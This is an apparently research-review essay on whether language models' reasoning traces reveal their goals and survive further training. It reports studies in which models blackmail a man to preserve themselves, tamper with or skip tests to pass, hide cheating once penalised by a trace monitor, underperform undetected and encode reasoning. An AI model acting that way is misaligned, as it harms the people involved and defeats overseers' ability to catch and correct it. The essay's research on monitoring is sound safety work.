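Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They kept the résumé the same and changed only the name, to suggest a man or a woman, Black or white. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified made rejection much more likely, and the name affected which considerations the model wrote down. Anyone can read "overqualified", a legitimate standard, in a single trace, but it takes many traces for the same résumé to see that the model applied it more readily to some names than to others.

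### Retargeting as a test

Even if researchers found a criterion, they might not be able to change it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an older post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a way to do so under the slogan "just retarget the search". If advanced networks contain a general-purpose search, researchers would find that search and the network's internal concept of what people want, then make that concept the search's target.

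The proposal assumes that the network's concepts resemble human ones and that its search can accept different targets. It leaves open which target to choose, and according to the post, a slightly wrong one could be disastrous in a very capable system.

Commenters mainly attacked the assumption about the search. One gave the example of Stockfish, whose search could in principle pursue any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. But the heuristics that make it fast were built for winning and would be useless for the new goal, as would its tables of solved endgames. Another pointed out that if a system compares only ten plans, most of its success comes from whatever generated them. Changing the criterion for choosing among them might achieve little if the generator still produces plans suited to the old goal.

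The reply was that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between two points, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the exit is. People also use the same brain for very different tasks at work. On this view, a general search would constantly call itself on smaller problems, so it would have to accept new targets, and researchers would need to change only the outermost target.

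The same idea gives a test for reasoning traces. An experimenter replaces a standard the model has written down with a different one, leaves everything else alone and lets the model continue. If the model's choice stays the same, the written standard wasn't guiding it. If the model does worse by the old standard but no better by the new one, the written standard mattered, but changing it only disrupted the search. The objective is separable if the model now does about as well by the new standard as it did by the old one.

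This test is harder to interpret when the edited trace conflicts with the user's request, because a model that detects the conflict may reasonably follow the request. The most informative standards to edit are therefore those the prompt doesn't specify, such as how much risk is acceptable in a plan.

### Removing or changing a stated goal

Macar and colleagues tested a stated goal by removing it, in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The models' traces often included sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like plain statements of the objective. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models, and had the models continue 100 times from each sentence.

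Deleting a sentence isn't enough, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept replacing any sentence that repeated the idea until it stayed out of the trace. For a sentence $S_i$, they then measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid S_i \text{ never reappears}) \,\|\, p(A)\,\big],$$

where $p(A)$ is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence present and $p(A')$ the distribution without it. The measure is zero if the two are identical.

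Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them changed the outcome by only about 0.001 to 0.003. A yes-or-no decision that moved from 50% to 53% would score about 0.002. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email the man about his affair, had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are closer to a rationalization than a cause.

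The most explicit statement of a goal was among the least important sentences, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read the objective from the trace. The experiment shows that, at least for these models and this scenario, the decision didn't depend on the written statement. Self-preservation may still have played a part, because the prompt described the whole situation and the model could respond to a threat to itself without writing that it was doing so.

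The effect of changing a trace also depends on how the experimenter changes it. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had little effect. When the researchers instead sampled many continuations from the model and kept one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. A model may ignore or correct a sentence that it would never have written at that point. So if a handwritten change of goal has no effect, the wording may be the reason.

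Other experiments change more or less of the text and get very different results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. When forced to act, the model gave the action from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on where the reasoning was cut, and its original action for that prompt only 13% to 17%. The text clearly has a strong influence on the action. But borrowed reasoning contains facts, plans and partial conclusions as well as goals, so the result doesn't show which of these the model followed.

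*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a much narrower edit, which changed statements about a file's state in an agent's finished reasoning but left the agent's plan in place. The edit shifted the model's internal estimate of the file's state, but only one pair of cases showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. The agent seems to have relied on the plan it had already written. Editing a goal after the model has formed a plan might have just as little effect, even if the goal had shaped that plan.

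Researchers can also change how a model searches without changing its objective. *VERS* (2026) translated a model's activations into a written explanation, edited the explanation and converted the change back into activations. After an edit towards doubt, the model's next paragraph opened with doubt 35.1% of the time, up from 8.8%. The edit made the model more likely to question its work but didn't give it a new standard for checking that work.

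The closest thing to a retargeting experiment comes from robotics. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a system that takes an instruction and camera images, writes a short chain of reasoning and then moves a robot. The researchers replaced an entity named in either the instruction or the reasoning with a different one. When only the reasoning named the wrong entity, the success rate fell by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction was wrong, replacing the system's reasoning with the correct version recovered 47.8 points of the lost success.

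Here the written goal does have some control over behaviour, and a person could use it to correct the robot. The second result is stronger evidence because the correct reasoning restored competent action towards a goal that the instruction no longer named. In the first, the robot failed more often at its original task, which it would also do if the edit had merely confused it. A named object is also a much simpler goal than a standard for judging proofs or budgets, and the robot's reasoning doesn't search through candidates and reject some. The same experiment on a reasoning model would have to change how the model ranks its options, then check whether it finds options that are good by the new ranking.

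## What further training does to the trace

If an experiment found that a written standard controlled a model's choices, the finding would apply only to the version tested. Developers keep training their models, and every round changes the weights that produce the candidates, the verdicts and the answer. After further training, the search might still be readable in the text, or the text might look the same while the choice depends on something else.

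### Four pressures

A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests. If its search were readable, the trace would include both options and the agent's reason for choosing one. Training can change that trace by rewarding only the outcome, rewarding the trace itself, penalizing length, or training the visible answer, with effects that spill over into the trace.

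When only the outcome is rewarded, an agent that passes the tests gets the same reward whatever it writes. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that the text may stay readable anyway, because it is useful. A model that has learned from human writing is more likely to skip the tests if it has just written that it will try to skip them. The sentence helps bring about a rewarded action, so training reinforces both. But the reward doesn't depend on what the words mean, so with enough training the agent's vocabulary could drift away from ordinary language. As the advantage calculation showed, a sentence that contributes nothing can also get the same credit as a useful one.

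Developers can also train on the trace itself, for example by penalizing any trace in which a monitor finds talk of tampering. The agent can avoid the penalty by repairing the program, in which case its trace is still accurate, or by tampering without writing about it, in which case the trace omits the option it chose.

Training can also change the trace less directly, through spillover. A developer may train only the visible answer, for example to omit details of a dangerous chemical, but the same weights produce the trace. An update that makes the answer more guarded may therefore make the trace more guarded too. If users see a summary of each trace before comparing answers, training on their preferences will also affect the traces. Baker and colleagues list both among the subtle pressures that need more research. Spillover could also help a reader if training for clear answers led to clearer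 traces.

Developers penalize long traces because every token costs money. A shorter trace may lose only repetition, such as checks the model makes after it has settled on an answer, which would make the search easier to follow. But the model could also stop writing out the options it rejects and compare them in its activations instead.

### Training against a monitor

Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier reasoning model, from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, while it trained on coding tasks. In one trace, the model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" by making a function always return true. This is close to a readable search because it contains two options, the difficulty of one, and a criterion (passing the tests) that differs from what the developers wanted.

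Two such hacks spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so Baker and colleagues could check how many a monitor had caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer than the agent:

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
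|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The trace clearly helped, but both hacks were crude, and the monitor may have missed subtler ones. The researchers had come across few hacks that it missed, though they had not looked systematically.

They then trained a less advanced agent that could edit the tests, despite instructions not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed only because of those edits. When the agent's trace didn't affect its reward, it soon cheated often, and by halfway through training a monitor that read only the trace caught nearly every case. A second agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests and didn't trigger the monitor. It cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical trace, this agent considered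 several sensible strategies and files to examine, then edited a test to make it pass. Counting the proposals in that trace would suggest a search, but the option the agent chose wasn't among them.

Early in training, the penalty on the trace only helped. About a quarter of the way through, hidden cheating began to rise quickly. A developer could stop before that point, but only with an independent measure of cheating, which is rarely available for real tasks.

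The experiment exaggerates how easily an agent can escape notice, because the monitor couldn't see the edits to the tests. Under the necessity argument, a more complicated hack might also need planning in the text. Still, the result complicates the older view that rewarding good reasoning steps is safer than rewarding outcomes. Baker and colleagues recommend rewarding only outcomes in some of the training so that the model can write freely, and suggest that developers might supervise only part of the trace.

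A monitor can influence training even when it plays no part in the reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used their monitor's warnings to decide which bugs in the training environments to investigate and fix. If they fix only the hacks that show up in traces, the others continue to earn rewards. They had seen no evidence of this effect but thought it possible.

### Monitorability during ordinary training

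OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines what happens when training does not penalise the trace. It introduces 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some change the input and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. Others test whether the monitor can predict something about the output, such as cheating. The kind closest to auditing a search uses problems with only a few valid routes to a solution. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took.

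In two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and did not fall much afterwards. OpenAI cautions that these are only two data points and that much larger runs might have different results. Most of the reasoning models it tested were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on a test for reasoning about pleasing the user.

Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This is consistent with larger models doing more of their reasoning in their activations. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was far from the trend.

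Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju examined the early rise more closely in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and format. Most of their tests insert a hint and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the hint changed the answer. The score multiplies the share of influenced traces that the monitor catches by the share of other traces that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

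The table shows average gains for the two models on science, programming and general questions. The first column of figures compares the best result in the first 300 steps with the original model, and the second shows any further gain over that best result:

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
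| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Picking the best early result makes the first figure look larger and the second smaller, because any peak is partly luck. Even so, the gains depended on the training data. Training the larger model on science made it harder to monitor on programming problems. An extra 600 steps of instruction-following tasks, which reward answers for meeting stated constraints, raised its average peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. This might be benign spillover, in which a habit of attending to constraints in the answer also affects the trace.

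Models that performed better weren't reliably easier to monitor. Monitorability scores tended to rise as a model's outputs became less varied, so a monitor may benefit partly because the model explores less. The gains also correlated with the answer and the trace attending more to the prompt, and with the answer attending less to the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". The tests put hints in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt might mention the hints more often without relying more on its reasoning.

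Xiong and colleagues ran a further test that eases that worry somewhat. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with the hint scores on most tasks for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one. Average attention is also only indirect evidence of what causes an answer.

The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.36 after mixed ones, but only 0.21 after hard ones. Allowing responses of up to 8,192 tokens in training, instead of 4,096, lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training.

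### Training for shorter traces

A limit during training is one of three length pressures that *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* compared in October 2026. Its authors trained three models, with four to eight billion parameters, on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. One method cut off every response at a fixed length, so an answer that came too late earned nothing. Another put a target length in the prompt and penalized any departure from it. The last compared each response with others to the same problem. For a response of $|y_i|$ tokens, in a group whose lengths run from $n_{\min}$ to $n_{\max}$, it computes

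$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}.$$

If the lengths run from 400 to 1,200 tokens, a right answer gets a bonus of 0.5 at 400 tokens, nothing at 800 and a penalty of 0.5 at 1,200, all multiplied by a chosen weight. A wrong answer never gets a bonus for being short.

What the paper calls faithfulness is how much a trace helps other language models predict the trained model's answer to a similar question. If they are right 60% of the time without the trace and 70% with it, the trace has supplied 10 of the 40 missing points, or 25%. This gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but not always where the traces had become much shorter:

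| Model and method | Trace shortened by | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, group comparison | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, group comparison | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, target length | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |

Most of the losses arose because the models answered less consistently, which no trace could make up for. In one task, predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target length, its traces still gave raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers followed glucose less closely. It now predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with moderately raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal levels, and the gain from reading its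 trace fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Monitorability held up better. In tests of whether a monitor could detect that a user's views had influenced the model's advice, no score fell by more than 0.08. Other tests added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular answer. On these, most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length.

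Under that short target, Qwen3-8B often left out the misleading remark. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. Either way, a reader would see a plausible argument for the answer but not that the remark had influenced it.

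A model can pass these tests without showing its search, because it can acknowledge an influence in one sentence and leave out every option it rejected. Length penalties can also change the text in odd ways. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which models got around a word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In its safety overview of 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have generally been poor at controlling what their traces contain, but Astra is better at it than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

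When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes get past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the necessity argument.

The overview says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the model's system card as saying that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions where nobody encourages the model to evade anything. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card describes the decrease as "substantial"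 and reports it across most output lengths. This suggests that the decrease isn't fully explained by Astra's narrower reasoning trees, which could give a monitor less to read than those of other recent models.

The overview doesn't say which pressure caused the change, or whether training caused it at all. Some reports have pointed to a looped architecture. Several experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies taking the technique further. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to 29 September and lists no revision to the monitorability results.

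### Whether usefulness keeps a trace readable

Optimists see no reason why outcome training would make the trace harder to read. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI describes the trace as a private space where the model can write anything without being penalized. Training then selects whatever text best helps the model reach a rewarded answer, and optimists expect that text to be readable because the model learned to reason from human writing.

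Outcome training penalizes a trace whenever the answer that follows scores badly, even if no monitor contributes to the reward. OpenAI points out that models may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards. For example, if an agent often loses reward after writing about tampering, training makes it less likely to write about it.

Text can also help a model without being readable, as the maze models trained on swapped traces showed. Baker and colleagues accept that, with enough reinforcement learning, a model could develop a language that no monitor understands.

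Usefulness also protects only the reasoning that a model benefits from writing down. A model needs to write out intermediate results in a long calculation, but it can copy a hint without them. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, models were less monitorable on harder questions. The researchers suggest that when an answer is too hard to derive, the model may take the hint without saying so. If so, the result is compatible with the necessity argument, because the model skipped the derivation that would have required text.

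The criterion a model uses to choose between candidates in a search is probably more like the hint than the derivation. For example, a preference for programs that resemble ones that used to pass is already in the weights, and the model can apply it to each draft without writing it out. Outcome training may therefore keep the candidates and intermediate results of a hard search in the trace while doing little to make the model write out how it chooses between them.

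### Three kinds of pathological trace

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, distinguish three kinds of faulty trace. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on its answer before writing the trace, which only justifies it. In encoded reasoning, the trace helps the model but uses a code that a reader can't follow. In internalized reasoning, the model computes in its activations while writing text whose content is irrelevant.

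They tell these apart by changing the trace and measuring how likely the model's original answer then is:

| Kind of trace | Trace removed | Trace paraphrased | Unrelated trace substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Less likely | No change | Less likely |
| Encoded | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Internalized | Less likely | No change | No change |
| Post-hoc | No change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

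If $p$ is the probability of the answer after the original trace and $p'$ its probability with no trace, the necessity of the trace is

$$\frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}.$$

A fall from 90% to 10% gives a score of 0.91. But a fall from 99% to 90% gives 0.83, so a high score doesn't always mean that the answer depended heavily on the trace. The other two measures have the same form.

Liu and colleagues tested the measures on versions of a seven-billion-parameter model that they had trained to show each problem. They used three puzzles, including date calculations and finding the largest island in a grid, and trained the model on 5,000 examples for each puzzle and each problem. The encoded version learned to replace numbers and key terms using a fixed codebook. The internalized version learned to write about a different puzzle before giving the right answer. The post-hoc version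 received the correct answer in its prompt.

Each measure mostly detected its intended problem, though the signal for encoded reasoning sometimes faded later in training. The post-hoc case was easy to detect because the answer was still in the prompt when the researchers removed the trace. The encoded and internalized versions were difficult to train without losing accuracy, which is mildly encouraging. Still, the encoded version shows that a trace can be both useful and unreadable, although the model learned its code from examples and not from outcome reward.

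A developer could run these checks throughout training without a monitor to interpret the text. But the checks would probably rate traces as healthy even when a professor's opinion had nudged them, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment, because those traces were in ordinary words and influenced the answer.

### Training information to pass through the trace

Developers can try to make the answer depend on the trace, instead of rewarding the trace for how it reads. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes that information should travel from the prompt $P$ to the trace $C$ and then to the answer $A$, with no direct route from prompt to answer. It sets three conditions: the trace should leave little uncertainty about the answer (low $H(A \mid C)$), the prompt should add almost nothing once the trace is known ($I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$), and changing the trace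 should change the answer.

Their four methods change how the model learns from the sampled responses and rewards, but not the responses or rewards themselves. One hides the prompt from the answer during the update. Another keeps the normal computation but blocks the learning signal along the direct route from prompt to answer. In a third, called CoT Gradient, only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to weight changes. The last disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes shortcuts from the prompt to the answer less reliable.

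In an arithmetic task, the prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught a one-billion-parameter model to follow the guess, mostly without mentioning it. All four methods made the guess appear in the trace much more often. This measure overcounts, because a trace that solves the problem correctly will contain the guessed number whenever the guess is right. A better test was to change the number in either the prompt or the trace and measure the effect on the answer. After ordinary training, changing the prompt affected the answer more than changing the trace. With three of the methods, changing the trace had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

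The next task was to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters learned to store the expected test results in a table and look them up. The smaller model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed the table and were typically about general debugging. Three of the methods made the table appear in the trace, CoT Gradient most reliably, but the model kept cheating. A reader could then see what the model was about to submit, though not necessarily why it used the table instead of repairing the program.

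After ordinary outcome training, the small model's trace did not mention its lookup table, whereas the agent that Baker and colleagues trained without pressure on its trace stated its plans there openly. The models and tasks differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that a small model can write a lookup table without planning it first.

In their hardest test, Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints, nor did it stop the model from following wrong hints. But when the model followed a hint, acknowledgments of the hint's influence continued to appear in the traces with CoT Gradient, whereas they became rarer during ordinary training.

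This is good evidence that developers can keep some influences visible without rewarding the model for writing about them, though it comes from fairly small models and shortcuts that are easy to recognize. The supporting measures of information flow are less certain, because Jia and colleagues checked them against outside judgments on only two models, and one measure ranked those two in the wrong order. None of the three tasks tested whether the trace recorded the options the model rejected, or whether someone could change its choice by editing a written standard.
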